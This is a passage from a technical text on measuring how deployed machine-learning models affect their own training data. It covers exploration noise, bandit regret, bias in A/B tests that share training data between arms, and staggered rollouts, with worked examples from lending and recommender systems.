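To learn the effect of a whole version, the lender can add the noise to the version itself, so that every borrower in a given week faces the same change. The regression is the same, but each version now gives only one observation of the market. For shocks with a spread of 1, the number of versions required for a standard error of 0.1 is:

| Spread of the noise in u | Versions required | Time with weekly retraining |
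|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10,000 | 192 years |
| 0.25 | 1,600 | 31 years |
| 0.5 | 400 | 8 years |
| 1 | 100 | 2 years |

With noise of 0.1, 10,000 independent borrowers gave the same precision in a single period, but only for the effect of a borrower's own interest rate. Serving different groups with different models would provide more observations per week, but the models can then influence each other if they share a training set.

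Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021), in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, propose a more drastic experiment. Instead of adding noise to the model that retraining produces, they deploy models with completely random parameters. They assume that the data form a location family, which means that a model with parameters θ shifts every data point by a linear amount:

z = z₀ + μθ

Here z₀ is what the data would be without the model's influence and μ is an unknown matrix. In the first stage, they draw each θ from a normal distribution, deploy it, and estimate μ by regressing the data on θ. They then repeatedly deploy a model with all its parameters set to zero to observe z₀. In the second stage, they can simulate the data that any other model would induce, and choose the model with the smallest loss on its own simulated data.

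Suppose a model has d parameters and the data have about as many dimensions. The two-stage method then needs a number of samples proportional to d/Δ to find a model within Δ of the best possible loss. General methods that do not model the shift need about d²/Δ². In a simulation of loan applicants who change their features to get better scores, a few thousand samples were enough for the two-stage method, while the general method had not fully converged after a million.

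This efficiency depends on the straight-line assumption. The regression also needs at least d different versions, so a model with a million parameters would need at least a million deployments. A real lender would struggle to justify even the first, because a model with random parameters sets interest rates unrelated to risk. Miller and colleagues note that other random distributions would work, as long as they vary every parameter. So a lender could use smaller changes, but it would need more versions for the same precision.

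The deployments must also last long enough to show the effect of interest. In the loop with feedback, raising u by 1 for one month raises the next x by 0.4. If u stays 1 higher, x eventually rises by 0.4 ÷ (1 − 0.5) = 0.8, because past defaults make later ones more likely. Frequent random changes to u are enough to estimate the 0.4 directly, but estimating the 0.8 from them also requires a model of how effects persist. *How to Learn when Data Gradually Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) develops a training method for this case, in which the data depend on both the current model and the state of the population before that model was deployed.

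### Learning from the steps of training

*How to Learn when Data Reacts to Your Model* (Izzo, Ying and Zou, 2021) introduces performative gradient descent, which uses the changes that training already makes to the model. The method starts with several ordinary training steps and records how the data change from one version of the model to the next. From these differences, it estimates how further changes to the parameters would shift the data, and it includes this shift when choosing the next step. The method assumes that the data distribution has a known form, such as a normal distribution with an unknown mean, and depends only on the current version of the model.

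One simulation sets the prices of five goods. Demand falls as prices rise, but retraining treats the latest demand as fixed, so higher prices always seem to bring in more revenue, and prices stay at the maximum allowed. Performative gradient descent measures the fall in demand and reaches the prices that maximize revenue.

The size of the steps matters. For a model with one parameter, if each measured average can be wrong by δ and two successive versions differ by s, the error in the estimated slope is at most

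2δ/s + M·s/2

where M limits how sharply the response curves. With δ = 0.01 and M = 1, this bound is 0.2 for steps of 0.2, but about 1 for steps of 0.02, because the measurement error is then large compared with the change in the model. With steps of 1, the bound is about 0.5, because the curve can bend between the two versions. As training approaches an optimum, its steps shrink and the estimate becomes unreliable, so the analysis includes a rule for stopping.

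The main algorithm adds no noise, so a drifting economy can bias its estimates, as it can bias any estimate from a retraining history. Random changes to the parameters would avoid this bias.

### Ruling out versions without deploying them

An organisation that explores to find a better model does not need to learn the effect of every version. Its performance is usually measured by regret, the total extra loss from the versions it deployed compared with deploying the best one throughout. Such problems are called bandit problems, after slot machines with unknown payouts. Jagadeesan, Zrnic and Mendler-Dünner (2022), in *Regret Minimization with Performative Feedback*, point out that deploying a model reveals more than pulling a slot machine's lever, because it produces a dataset on which the developer can test any other model.

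That test is not exact, because the other model would induce different data if deployed. But if the data change only gradually with the parameters, the error has a limit:

|true loss of θ′ − loss of θ′ on data from θ| ≤ L·ε·(distance between θ and θ′)

Here ε limits how fast the data shift as the parameters change, and L limits how fast the loss changes with the data. Suppose the deployed model has a loss of 0.20, and another model at a distance of 0.1 has a loss of 0.30 on the same data. If L·ε is 0.5, the second model would have a loss of at least 0.25 if deployed, so the developer can rule it out without deploying it.

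The algorithm repeatedly deploys models spread over the remaining possibilities and uses each dataset to eliminate others. Over T deployments, its regret grows at most in proportion to √T plus a term of the form

T^((d+1)/(d+2)) × (L·ε)^(d/(d+2))

up to logarithmic factors. In this formula, d measures the size of the set of nearly optimal models and is at most the number of parameters. If deployment doesn't affect the data at all, the second term disappears, because one dataset can then evaluate every model. With strong feedback and d = 10, it grows as T^(11/12), so the average loss per deployment improves very slowly.

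This method relies on continuity instead of positivity, as comparisons at a cut-off do. The developer must choose ε in advance, but ε is a limit on the feedback that the developer wants to measure. If L·ε were actually 1.5 in the example, the other model's loss could be as low as 0.15, and the developer could have eliminated a better model. The theory also assumes a stateless map.

### Stopping too early

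A system that always uses its best current estimate may stop learning while the estimate is still wrong. Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins studied this problem, now known as incomplete learning, in 1982. For example, suppose average demand at price p is 10 − p, so the best price is 5, for revenue of 5 × 5 = 25. A seller who believes that demand is 12 − 1.5p will charge 4 and expect to sell 6 units. Average sales at that price are 6, so the records match the belief, but revenue is 24 instead of 25.

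The same thing can happen at other prices. A seller who believes that demand is 16 − 4p charges 2, sells 8 as expected, and earns 16. Random variation in sales may shift the estimates at first, but each new observation has less effect as data accumulate at nearly the same price. Harrison, Keskin and Zeevi (2010), in *Bayesian Dynamic Pricing Policies*, study the simplest case, in which the seller knows that one of two demand models is correct. If both models predict the same sales at some price, data from that price can't distinguish between them.

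Keskin and Zeevi (2014), in *Dynamic Pricing with an Unknown Demand Model*, calculate the smallest possible loss of revenue when demand is linear. Over T periods, this loss grows in proportion to √T if the seller starts with no knowledge of the demand curve, but only to log T if the seller knows the average demand at one price. Over ten years of weekly decisions, √T is about 23 and log T about 6. A seller who knows that sales average 6 at a price of 4 needs only the slope of the line, and can estimate it from sales at any other price. A lender with years of data from one version of its model is in a similar position if the market has not changed since.

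### Why the cost grows as √T

A simplified calculation explains the square root. Suppose a lender adds noise of variance v to u for T rounds, and its loss each round is the square of its deviation from the best rule. The noise then adds about vT to the total loss. After the T rounds, the lender's estimate of the feedback effect has a variance of about 1/(vT). If it uses that estimate to set its rule for another T rounds, the error adds about 1/(vT) per round, or 1/v in total. The combined loss, vT + 1/v, is smallest when v = 1/√T, where it equals 2√T.

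Simchowitz and Foster (2020), in *Naive Exploration is Optimal for Online LQR*, prove a general result of this kind for systems like the linear loop, with many measurements and controls and a cost that depends on the squares of both. Their proof uses pairs of systems that produce identical data under the best rule for one of them, as the two worlds do under u = 0.5x. To tell such systems apart, a learner has to depart from that rule, which adds to the cost. In general, no algorithm can avoid an extra cost of order √T. A simple algorithm that follows the best rule for its current estimates and adds random noise achieves this order, apart from logarithmic factors. The extra cost is also proportional to the number of controls and to the square root of the number of measurements.

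The cheapest amount of exploration may still leave the effect uncertain. For 520 weekly versions, the simplified calculation gives noise with a spread of about 0.21 and a standard error for b of 0.21, roughly half the true effect of 0.4. A lender that wants an accurate measurement, for example to show a regulator, has to explore more than it would just to set good interest rates.

Exploration may also have to continue indefinitely. Keskin and Zeevi (2015), in *Chasing Demand*, study sellers whose demand curve changes over time. As demand changes, old experiments become less informative, and a seller that stops exploring may not notice that the best price has moved.

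### When varied users are enough

Differences between users sometimes provide enough variation without deliberate exploration. Bastani, Bayati and Khosravi (2017), in *Mostly Exploration-Free Algorithms for Contextual Bandits*, study a system that chooses between two options for each user based on the user's features. They prove that always choosing the option that looks better can achieve the best possible growth rate of regret, provided users are diverse enough that each option still goes to people with a wide range of features.

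Suppose the default rate is linear in debt under each of two loan types, with different slopes. If the lender gives one type to everyone above a certain debt level and the other to everyone below it, each group still contains a range of debts, so the lender can fit both lines and find where they cross. Errors in the early estimates lead the lender to give some borrowers near the boundary the wrong loan, and their results help correct the lines.

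Positivity still fails, and the straight lines fill the gap. If they are wrong, so are the predictions for borrowers far from the boundary.

Bastani and colleagues also propose Greedy-First, an algorithm that starts without exploration and adds it only if the data suggest it is necessary. *Adaptive Exploration in Linear Contextual Bandit* (Hao, Lattimore and Szepesvári, 2019) gives another adaptive algorithm, whose regret grows even more slowly than log T under favourable conditions. These results apply when an algorithm chooses separately for many users and benefits from the differences between them, which it cannot do when the whole market shares a single version.

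### Who bears the cost

Regret usually measures the developer's losses. If a lender raised half its borrowers' rates and lowered the other half's by the same amount, its profit might hardly change, but the first half would pay more. Bastani and colleagues say exploration may be unethical in settings such as clinical trials.

The choice of noise affects how the harm is distributed. Wager and colleagues suggest that if the largest change to a prediction matters most, the noise could be either +ε or −ε at random. With ε = 0.1, this gives the same precision as normally distributed noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, but no prediction moves by more than 0.1. The largest of 10,000 draws of the normal noise would typically be about 0.4.

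Exploration can also make small changes for many people or large changes for a few. With unit shocks, reaching a standard error of 0.1 takes either 10,000 borrowers with changes of 0.1 or 400 borrowers with changes of 0.5. If harm is proportional to the size of the change, the larger changes do less total harm (400 × 0.5 = 200, compared with 10,000 × 0.1 = 1,000). If harm grows with the square of the change, the totals are equal. If it grows faster than that, perhaps because a large increase bankrupts people who could have absorbed a small one, many small changes are better.

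A developer can also set limits on exploration before it starts. *Exploration-free Algorithms for Multi-group Mean Estimation* (2025) describes 2022 work by Wan and colleagues that treats exploration as a design problem with a safety constraint. Their method looks for the most informative way to collect data within that constraint. For a lender, this might mean randomizing rates only within a range it considers acceptable for each applicant. The data would then not cover rates outside that range.

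### An experiment by outsiders

Regulators and researchers usually can't add noise to a company's model, but they may be able to change what its users see. Mendler-Dünner, Carovano and Hardt (2024) did this for online search in *An engine not a camera*. They built a browser extension, PowerMeter, that randomly rearranged participants' search results in the background to imitate updates to the search algorithm. They analysed tens of thousands of clicks to measure how far a search engine can steer web traffic by rearranging its results.

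*Performative Power* (2022) uses an earlier estimate, which Narayanan and Kalyanam made from search advertising records rather than an experiment. Moving an advertisement from the second position to the first added 0.0048 clicks per display, an increase of about 21% over the second position's average of 0.0233. Better advertisements tend to get better positions, so an estimate from records depends on the analysts having accounted for this. The browser extension avoids that problem by randomizing the arrangement.

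Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's case study is the European Commission's antitrust investigation into whether Google favoured its own comparison shopping service. They suggest combining the effect of position in the search results with the share of a shopping site's traffic that comes through Google to get a conservative lower limit on Google's ability to steer visitors to or away from the site.

The experiment measures how a change in search results affects the clicks of the person who sees it. The search engine's model does not change, and the participants' clicks are a tiny part of its data. If an update gave everyone the new arrangement, websites might respond by changing their pages, and the search engine would train its next model on the new pattern of clicks. The extension can't reproduce either effect. People who agree to install it may also differ from other users, so applying the findings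 to everyone requires a further assumption.

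## Does an A/B test work when both models learn from the same data?

A company that controls its own model can run an A/B test, which is a fuller experiment than a browser extension allows. It randomly assigns each user to one of two groups, or arms, serves each arm a different model, and compares the average outcomes. Every user could have been assigned to either arm, so positivity holds for which model serves a user. But both models usually keep retraining during the test on records from both arms. Every user is then served by a model trained on the same mixture of records, and neither arm shows what would happen if one model served the whole market and trained on the results.

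### A test that finds half the effect

Suppose a lender tests a new procedure for turning its model's forecast into interest rates. The default rate in each arm, in percent, is

default rate = 5 + 1 (new procedure only) + 0.5 × forecast

The forecast is a single number that retraining sets to the previous month's average default rate. A higher forecast raises interest rates and therefore defaults. The default rate settles at 10% if everyone is under the old procedure (5 + 0.5 × 10 = 10) and at 12% if everyone is under the new one (6 + 0.5 × 12 = 12), so the full-deployment effect is 2 percentage points.

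The lender starts with a forecast of 10 and assigns half its borrowers to each arm:

| Month | Old, pooled training | New, pooled training | Difference | Old, separate training | New, separate training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 1 |
| 2 | 10.25 | 11.25 | 1 | 10 | 11.5 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 10.375 | 11.375 | 1 | 10 | 11.75 | 1.75 |
| Eventually | 10.5 | 11.5 | 1 | 10 | 12 | 2 |

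With pooled training, the difference stays at 1 no matter how long the test lasts or how many borrowers take part, because each change in the forecast moves both arms equally. Each arm also ends up half a point from its full-deployment level. With a separate forecast for each arm, the difference approaches 2, but a lender that stopped after four months and averaged the monthly differences would report only about 1.5. Retraining on a year of records instead of a month would slow the approach further.

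### Symbiosis bias

Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023) call this problem symbiosis bias in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*. They write a user's outcome as Y(z, d), where z is the algorithm that serves the user and d is the data it has trained on. The full-deployment effect compares Y(new, data from the new algorithm only) with Y(old, data from the old algorithm only). A pooled test shows only Y(new, mixed data) or Y(old, mixed data) for each user, so it reveals neither outcome in that comparison, whereas an ordinary experiment reveals one of the two outcomes it compares for each user.

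The positivity problem here is that the data lack whole training histories. If a coin toss assigns each of 10,000 borrowers to the old or new procedure, the chance that all of them get the new one is 1 in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰.

One arm of an A/B test can affect the other even if users do not know or influence one another. *A Common Misassumption in Online Experiments with Machine Learning Models* (Jeunen, 2023) describes two ways this can happen. The models may train on the same records, or they may use the same features, such as a numerical summary of each item that the platform keeps updating from everyone's clicks. Jeunen argues that pooling data is widespread because a single database is simpler to run and gives each model more data. Companies may also care more about improving a metric than about measuring an effect accurately.

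Brennan and colleagues looked for symbiosis bias in a test that randomized countries instead of users on a large recommender system. The treatment promoted recently published content. Engagement with this content rose more in control countries whose users' tastes overlapped more with those in treated countries. We would expect this if the shared system had learned from the treated countries' data which new items were good. Among the treated countries, this correlation was close to zero. The researchers caution that this before-and-after comparison is not rigorous evidence, and countries with similar tastes could have followed similar trends anyway.

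A redesigned thumbnail at the gaming platform Roblox had no significant effect in two tests but appeared to have a positive effect after each launch. Zheng and Zhao (2025) report this case in *Algorithm Adaptation Bias in Recommendation System Online Experiments*, along with several changes to ranking algorithms whose measured benefits also grew after launch. They suggest that creators adapted their thumbnails to the new format and that popular items then gained more exposure. But they give no figures, and other changes after launch could have contributed.

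Zheng and Zhao expect that the bias will usually favour the existing model, because it generates most of the data. In the lender's example, however, pooling hides half of the extra defaults, which makes the new procedure look better than it is.

They also suggest increasing the treated share in stages and checking whether the measured effect grows. For the lender, the measured effect would be 1 at every share. The overall default rate would be more informative, since it would rise from 10% to 12% as the treated share went from none to all. But to attribute that rise to the procedure, the lender would have to assume that nothing else had changed.

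### When the test picks the wrong algorithm

Pooling can also reverse the result of a test. For example, a lender might have two loan offers, one that 80% of customers repay and one that 20% repay. A greedy algorithm tries each offer once and then always chooses the one with the better record. There is a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) that the better offer fails on its first trial and the worse one succeeds, in which case the greedy algorithm never tries the better offer again. In an A/B test with pooled data, the other arm's algorithm may keep trying the better offer, and the greedy algorithm can use those results to correct its mistake without running the extra trials itself.

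Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, work out when sharing data changes which algorithm wins. When each algorithm runs alone, the greedy algorithm's expected regret grows in proportion to the number of rounds, T, while a well-tuned exploring algorithm's grows only as log T. When the two share data, the greedy algorithm's regret stays below a constant, while the exploring algorithm's still grows at least as fast as log T. The greedy algorithm is therefore expected to win a long enough test, although it would do far worse than the exploring algorithm if deployed alone.

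The comparison is correct when the worse algorithm explores too much. It keeps trying poor options whether or not it has the other arm's data, so its losses remain. Li and colleagues prove this for two standard families of exploring algorithms, one that tries a random option with a certain probability and one that gives a bonus to options with few observations. They observe from these cases that a pooled test is wrong about algorithms that over-exploit and right about those that over-explore, but they don't prove it for all algorithms.

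Jeunen found a similar reversal in a simulation with 11 items, whose click rates ranged from 5% to 15%. Five learning methods each made 2 million recommendations. With pooled data, the greedy methods did far better than Thompson sampling, which chooses each item with the probability that it is the best one given the evidence so far. With separate data, Thompson sampling did best, and a method that sometimes recommended items at random rose from last place to second.

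A company may not know in advance whether its new algorithm explores too little. Li and colleagues propose treating it as a warning sign if the overall average outcome gets worse as the apparent winner receives more traffic. This would eventually happen with the greedy algorithm, because the other arm would become too small to supply enough exploration. But even a small arm may supply enough, so the decline might not appear until the greedy algorithm had nearly all the traffic, and a test that stopped at half the traffic could miss it.

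### Separating the arms

Brennan and colleagues compare three designs that limit the sharing. Their model adds up an algorithm's direct effect and the contribution that other users' data make to its recommendations. Let γ₀ be the total contribution of data from the old algorithm if everyone used it, and γ₁ the same for the new algorithm. If half the users are in each arm and a given record is equally useful to both algorithms, the bias of a pooled test is

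γ₀ − γ₁

For the lender, γ₁ exceeds γ₀ by 1 percentage point, so the bias is −1 and the test gives 1 instead of 2.

Clustered assignment groups users whose data inform each other's recommendations, then assigns each whole group to one arm. Only learning that crosses between groups causes bias. If this is 30% of the total, the lender's bias shrinks to −0.3 and the test gives 1.7. But the estimate is usually less precise. If everyone in a group behaves alike, 10,000 borrowers in 100 groups provide no more information than 100 independent borrowers.

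A data-diverted test assigns users individually but trains each model only on its own arm's records. The formula for the bias is then (γ₀ − γ₁)/2, which would give 1.5 for the lender. This formula assumes that half the data make half the contribution. The table gave 2 because the lender's model only needs an average, and half the borrowers have the same average as all of them. Real models probably fall between these two cases, depending on how much they still improve with more data.

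In recommender systems, the two arms also share the catalogue of items. If the new algorithm makes an unknown video popular, users in the other arm may see it too. *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (2023) therefore splits both users and items at random, and recommends each arm's items only to that arm's users. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) uses the same design and argues that a test on, for example, 5% of users and 5% of the catalogue will show the same effect as one on all users and the whole catalogue. This assumes that an algorithm's advantage does not depend on the size of the catalogue.

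Pinterest evaluated this design and rejected it. Gudmundsson, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *PinEqualizer*, explain that splitting every catalogue across search and recommendations would cost too much. A test on a fraction of the content also could not accurately measure how users would respond to all of it, and the smaller selection would make the service worse for participants. They instead use ordinary user-level tests and measure engagement with content that has had little exposure so far. They consider leakage between the arms minimal, partly because an item drops out of this metric once it is established. They report no comparison with a separated test to confirm this.

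Brennan and colleagues tested all three designs in a simulation of 100 users and 1,000 items, with ten new items in each period. In the worst cases, a pooled test exaggerated the rate at which users took up an algorithm's recommendations almost tenfold. In the main comparison, every design reduced the bias relative to pooling. Splitting both users and items reduced it most, and clustering least. But clustering had the advantage of not creating a new bias in the opposite direction by leaving the algorithms short of data or items.

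### Weighted training

*Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (Si, 2024) proposes a way to use records from both arms without mixing their effects. Suppose the old algorithm shows 600 short videos and 400 long ones, while the new algorithm shows 400 short and 600 long. The pooled data contain 1,000 of each. The new algorithm generated 40% of the short-video records, so its model weights every short-video record in the pool by 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8, where 0.5 is the share of users in its arm. Each long-video record gets a weight of 0.6 ÷ 0.5 = 1.2. The weighted data then contain the equivalent of 800 short videos and 1,200 long ones, which matches the new algorithm's 40:60 mix.

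With many features, a classifier estimates the weights. The procedure starts with two copies of the current model, one for each arm, and repeats the following steps:

1. Assign each arriving user to the new algorithm with probability p, and record the features X of the recommended item and user, the outcome, and the arm.
2. Use the classifier to estimate e(X), the probability that a record with features X came from the new algorithm's arm.
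3. Retrain the new algorithm's model with weights e(X)/p, and the old algorithm's model with weights (1 − e(X))/(1 − p).
4. Update the classifier with the latest records.

At the end, the analyst compares average outcomes in the two arms as usual.

Si proves that the correct weights reproduce each arm's own distribution of data, and that they have the smallest average square of any weights that do this. In the video example, that average is 1.04, compared with 2 for separate training, which gives weights of 2 and 0. The 2,000 records are therefore worth about 1,920 unweighted ones to each model instead of 1,000. If the two algorithms show the same mix of videos, all the weights are 1 and every record counts in full. Weighted training is the same as separate training if the algorithms never show the same kinds of video.

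The proof assumes that the algorithm affects the outcome only through what it recommends, so two records with the same features are equally informative whichever arm they came from. The lender's procedure violates this assumption because it raises the default rate of otherwise identical borrowers by a percentage point. If the weights were based on features alone, they would all be 1 and the measured effect would remain 1. Si notes that the classifier can also use the outcome. In the lender's first month, the arms' default rates are 11% and 10%, so a default is more likely to have come from the new procedure and gets a weight of 1.048 in the new procedure's model. This raises the pooled rate of 10.5% to the correct 11%. But the lender can find that weight only by comparing default rates between the arms, so in this case the method saves no data over separate training.

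Weighting also doesn't remove other kinds of interference. For example, a video that became popular in one arm could still attract viewers in the other.

Si tested the method on a simulated video platform with 1.28 million users. The two algorithms gave slightly different importance to the chance that a user would finish a video. The table shows errors in the estimated effect on the share of short videos, in percentage points, over 100 repeated tests:

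| Training during the test | Bias, half of users treated | Spread of estimates, half treated | Bias, 20% treated | False alarms when the algorithms were identical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | +1.8 | 0.2 | +1.7 | 4% |
| Separate | −0.3 | 1.5 | −1.9 | 94% |
| Weighted | +0.2 | 0.4 | +0.2 | 45% |
| None (both models frozen) | +1.1 | 0.1 | +1.3 | 6% |

Weighted training had the smallest bias, even though its classifier was barely better than guessing. When only 20% of users were in the treated arm, separate training was about as biased as pooling, but in the opposite direction.

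The last column shows a serious problem for both separate and weighted training, since a standard test should give false alarms only 5% of the time. With separate training, two identical algorithms receive different random records and develop slightly different models, each of which affects everyone in its arm. The usual standard error was about 15 times too small because it treats the hundreds of thousands of users in each arm as independent, when they all share one training history. Si calls for new inference methods to handle this.

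### The price of separation

Separate training gives each model less data than it would have in full deployment. This can change which one wins, because some models need more data than others. Suppose that with n training records, a large new model has an average error of 0.10 + 2,000/n and a smaller old one has 0.11 + 500/n. The company collects a million records in total:

| Records for the new model | Records for the old model | New model's error | Old model's error |
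|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 (full deployment) | 1,000,000 (full deployment) | 0.102 | 0.1105 |
| 500,000 | 500,000 | 0.104 | 0.111 |
| 100,000 | 900,000 | 0.120 | 0.1106 |
| 100,000 | 100,000 | 0.120 | 0.115 |

The new model does better than the old one in full deployment and in an even split, but worse when it has only 10% of the data. The last row shows a three-way split described by Brennan and colleagues, which compares two small arms of equal size and gives everyone else the old algorithm. This removes the old model's advantage in data, but the new model still does worse because 100,000 records are too few for it.

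Separate training may also give users in the test worse recommendations. In Si's simulation with 20% of users treated, it lowered the treated users' average score on the platform's own objective by about 0.5% compared with full deployment. That is small for one test, but large platforms run many at once. Each test also needs its own copies of the models and data, and Zheng and Zhao say this infrastructure can be prohibitively expensive.

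### Sharing only some records

A company can also keep only the other arm's records where the two models would have acted alike. *BAFF* (Oh, Youn and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to advertising auctions. An advertising company's model chooses an advertisement for each available space and bids for the space. The company gets a training record only if it wins, so the model determines which advertisements and which auctions appear in the data.

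For each record from the old model, the filter calculates how far below first place the new model would have ranked the chosen advertisement, as a fraction of all the candidates, and how much less it would have bid, as a fraction of the old bid. The new model trains on the record only if both numbers are below chosen limits. For example, if the advertisement would have ranked third of 30 and the bid would have been 0.80 instead of 1.00, the two numbers are 2/30 (about 0.07) and 0.2. The filter would keep this record if both limits were 0.5, but discard it if the bid limit were 0.1.

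The supporting theory uses ridge regression, a simple linear method, and shows that the filter helps if the discarded records are sufficiently more misleading than the retained ones. An analyst would still have to check whether the filter meets this assumption.

Oh and colleagues simulated auctions in which the two models chose different advertisements 80% of the time. They trained a reference model on data from a full deployment of the new model, then measured how far other models' choices diverged from the reference model's. The divergence was 0.00661 with pooled data, 0.00080 with separate data and 0.00051 with a strict filter that kept only records where both models chose the same advertisement. The strict filter kept 22% of the old model's records. With a looser filter that kept 65%, the divergence was 0.00287, much worse than with separate data, which excludes all of the old model's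 records.

They then ran a live test for one advertiser. The new model first served all the traffic for two days, to produce a reference model free of the old model's data. For the next two days, the old model and the reference each served half, to produce mixed data. Finally, five frozen models each served a fifth of the traffic for three days:

| Model | Cost per click (local currency) | 95% confidence interval |
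|---|---|---|
| Reference | 19.58 | 13.33 to 32.16 |
| Pooled data | 9.73 | 5.95 to 20.08 |
| Separate data | 10.74 | 7.08 to 16.59 |
| Filter on bids only | 20.02 | 12.16 to 34.61 |
| Filter on bids and advertisements | 24.94 | 10.78 to 131.49 |

Both filtered models came closer to the reference than the other two did, but the intervals are too wide to establish a ranking. The simulation does not support this ranking either, since the filter on bids alone did no better there than pooling, and the filter on both did worse than separation. Oh and colleagues conclude that the best filter depends on the setting, so a company has to find it by experiment. Their own experiment began by giving the new model all the traffic, and most A/B tests are meant to help decide whether to do that.

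### Frozen versions and retraining rules

A company can avoid the training loop by freezing both models for the length of the test. If the lender keeps its forecast at 10, the default rates are 10% and 11% every month, a difference of 1 percentage point. This difference correctly measures the effect of the new procedure at a fixed forecast. The lender could not have measured that effect from its deterministic retraining records, in which the same history always led to the same treatment. But the difference does not include the further percentage point that retraining would add. To exclude retraining entirely, the lender must also freeze any features it calculates from recent records of both arms.

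A test of two retraining rules has to let each rule produce its own series of versions from its own data. In the lender's separate arms, the forecasts eventually reach 10% and 12%. The lender could then freeze both forecasts and try each with the new procedure, which would give default rates of 11% and 12%. The default rate is 10% with the old procedure and the old forecast, so 1 percentage point of the full 2-point effect comes from the procedure and 1 from the change in the forecast.

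A bad learning algorithm can still produce a good model. After a pooled test, the greedy algorithm with two loan offers would probably have learned which one was better, and a frozen copy would do well against almost any competitor. But if the algorithm had to learn about new offers on its own, it would still sometimes settle on the worse one. Comparing frozen copies would help a lender choose which model to serve next week, but not how to train its models for the next few years.

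The two tests also provide different amounts of evidence. If the lender compares frozen versions and borrowers don't affect one another, each borrower is a separate observation, so a few thousand may be enough. A test of retraining rules with two arms provides only two training histories, however many borrowers are in each arm. To distinguish a better rule from a lucky series of versions, the lender needs several separate histories under each rule. It could get them, for example, by assigning each rule to several regions and retraining separately in each.

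## What do staggered rollouts and holdout groups identify?

A lender can introduce a new pricing procedure in some regions before others. The regions still waiting show what happens without the procedure, so the lender can compare them with the regions that have started. As the rollout proceeds, fewer regions remain for comparison, and eventually none do. A holdout group keeps a comparison available for longer, but its members miss any benefit from the model.

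### Regions that start at different times

Suppose regions A, B and C adopt the new procedure in months 2, 3 and 4, and each retrains a model on its own borrowers. Default rates rise everywhere by 2 percentage points a month for unrelated reasons. The procedure adds 1 point to the default rate in a region's first month of use, 1.5 in the second and 1.75 in the third, as it did in the separately trained arms of the A/B test.

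| Month | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 11 | 9 |
| 2 | 12 + 1 = 13 | 13 | 11 |
| 3 | 14 + 1.5 = 15.5 | 15 + 1 = 16 | 13 |
| 4 | 16 + 1.75 = 17.75 | 17 + 1.5 = 18.5 | 15 + 1 = 16 |

Between months 1 and 2, the default rate rises by 3 points in A and by 2 in B and C, so the first-month effect is 1 point. Between months 1 and 3, it rises by 5.5 points in A and by 4 in C, so the second-month effect is 1.5 points. This method, called difference-in-differences, allows the regions to start at different levels but assumes parallel trends, meaning that without the new procedure their rates would have changed by the same amount.

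By month 4, no untreated region is left. The rate in A has risen by 7.75 points since month 1, and the lender can't tell how much of that would have happened anyway. If the background rise in month 4 was 1.75 instead of 2, the third-month effect is 2 instead of 1.75. The lender could estimate the background rise by assuming that the first month of use has the same effect in every region. The rate in C rises by 3 points in month 4, and subtracting a first-month effect of 1 leaves a background rise of 2. But if the lender keeps revising its model, C may not start with the same version as A, so their first-month effects may differ.

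*Difference-in-Differences with Multiple Time Periods* (2018), by Callaway and Sant'Anna, generalises these comparisons. It groups units by the period g in which they start and defines a separate average effect, ATT(g, t), for each group in each period t. This covers every possible history because, under staggered adoption, a unit that has started never stops, as *Difference-in-Differences when Parallel Trends Holds Conditional on Covariates* (2024) explains. With units that have not yet started as controls, the estimate is

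(change in group g from period g − 1 to t) − (change over the same periods among units not served by t)

The controls can also be units that are never treated. *Two-Way Fixed Effects and Differences-in-Differences with Heterogeneous Treatment Effects* (2021) says that not-yet-treated units form a larger group and may give more precise estimates. But *Difference-in-Differences for Policy Evaluation* (2022) notes that a comparison with never-treated units can rest on a weaker assumption, since only their trends have to match.

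Two-way fixed effects, a common regression, instead fits one constant for each region, one for each month, and a single effect. On the table above, it returns 0.825, smaller than any of the true effects. The regression uses regions that have already started as controls for those that start later. In month 4, for example, it compares C with A, where the effect is still growing by 0.25, so the comparison understates the effect in C.

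### Drawing the order at random

The lender might start with A because defaults are rising fastest there. If the background rise in A is 3 points a month rather than 2, the rate in A rises by 4 points in month 2, and the lender estimates a first-month effect of 2 points when the true effect is 1.

Now suppose the lender draws the order at random. The fast-rising region has a one in three chance of going first, which makes the estimate 1 point too high. Otherwise, one of the slower regions goes first, and the estimate is 0.5 points too low. The average error is zero. A random order makes the trends parallel on average, so the lender doesn't have to assume anything about them. It still has to assume that the regions don't affect each other and that nobody changes their behaviour in anticipation of the launch.

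Parallel trends is a stronger assumption, and it also depends on the scale. Rates that rise from 10% to 12% and from 20% to 22% are parallel in percentage points but not in relative terms, since the first grew by a fifth and the second by a tenth. An analyst can check whether trends were parallel before the launch, but the trends could still have diverged afterwards.

Medical researchers call a trial with a random order of adoption a stepped-wedge design, because the treated cells form a staircase in the table. Every region is untreated at the beginning and treated at the end, so a before-and-after comparison would count the background rise as an effect. Researchers therefore have to compare regions within the same month. They also need enough regions, because three regions can adopt in only six orders, and even the most extreme result would occur by chance one time in six if the procedure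 had no effect. Twelve regions that start in three groups of four have 34,650 possible orders.

In a staggered rollout, a language model developer might release a new version to chosen customers, such as large companies with their own security staff, a month before everyone else. The order is not random, so if those companies were already expanding their use of the model faster than other customers, that difference would look like an effect of the new version. The developer could instead list suitable customers and choose by lottery which of them get early access. That would allow a fair comparison among the customers on the list, but not with those who were never eligible.

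### When the regions share a model

Each region in the table had its own model. Suppose instead that all three share one forecast, which retrains every month on the average default rate across the regions. Both the old and the new procedure use the forecast, and each point on the forecast adds half a point to the default rate, as before. The table shows how far the rollout raises each region's default rate above its background level:

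| Month | Region A | Region B | Region C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.17 | 1.17 | 0.17 |
| 4 | 1.42 | 1.42 | 1.42 |

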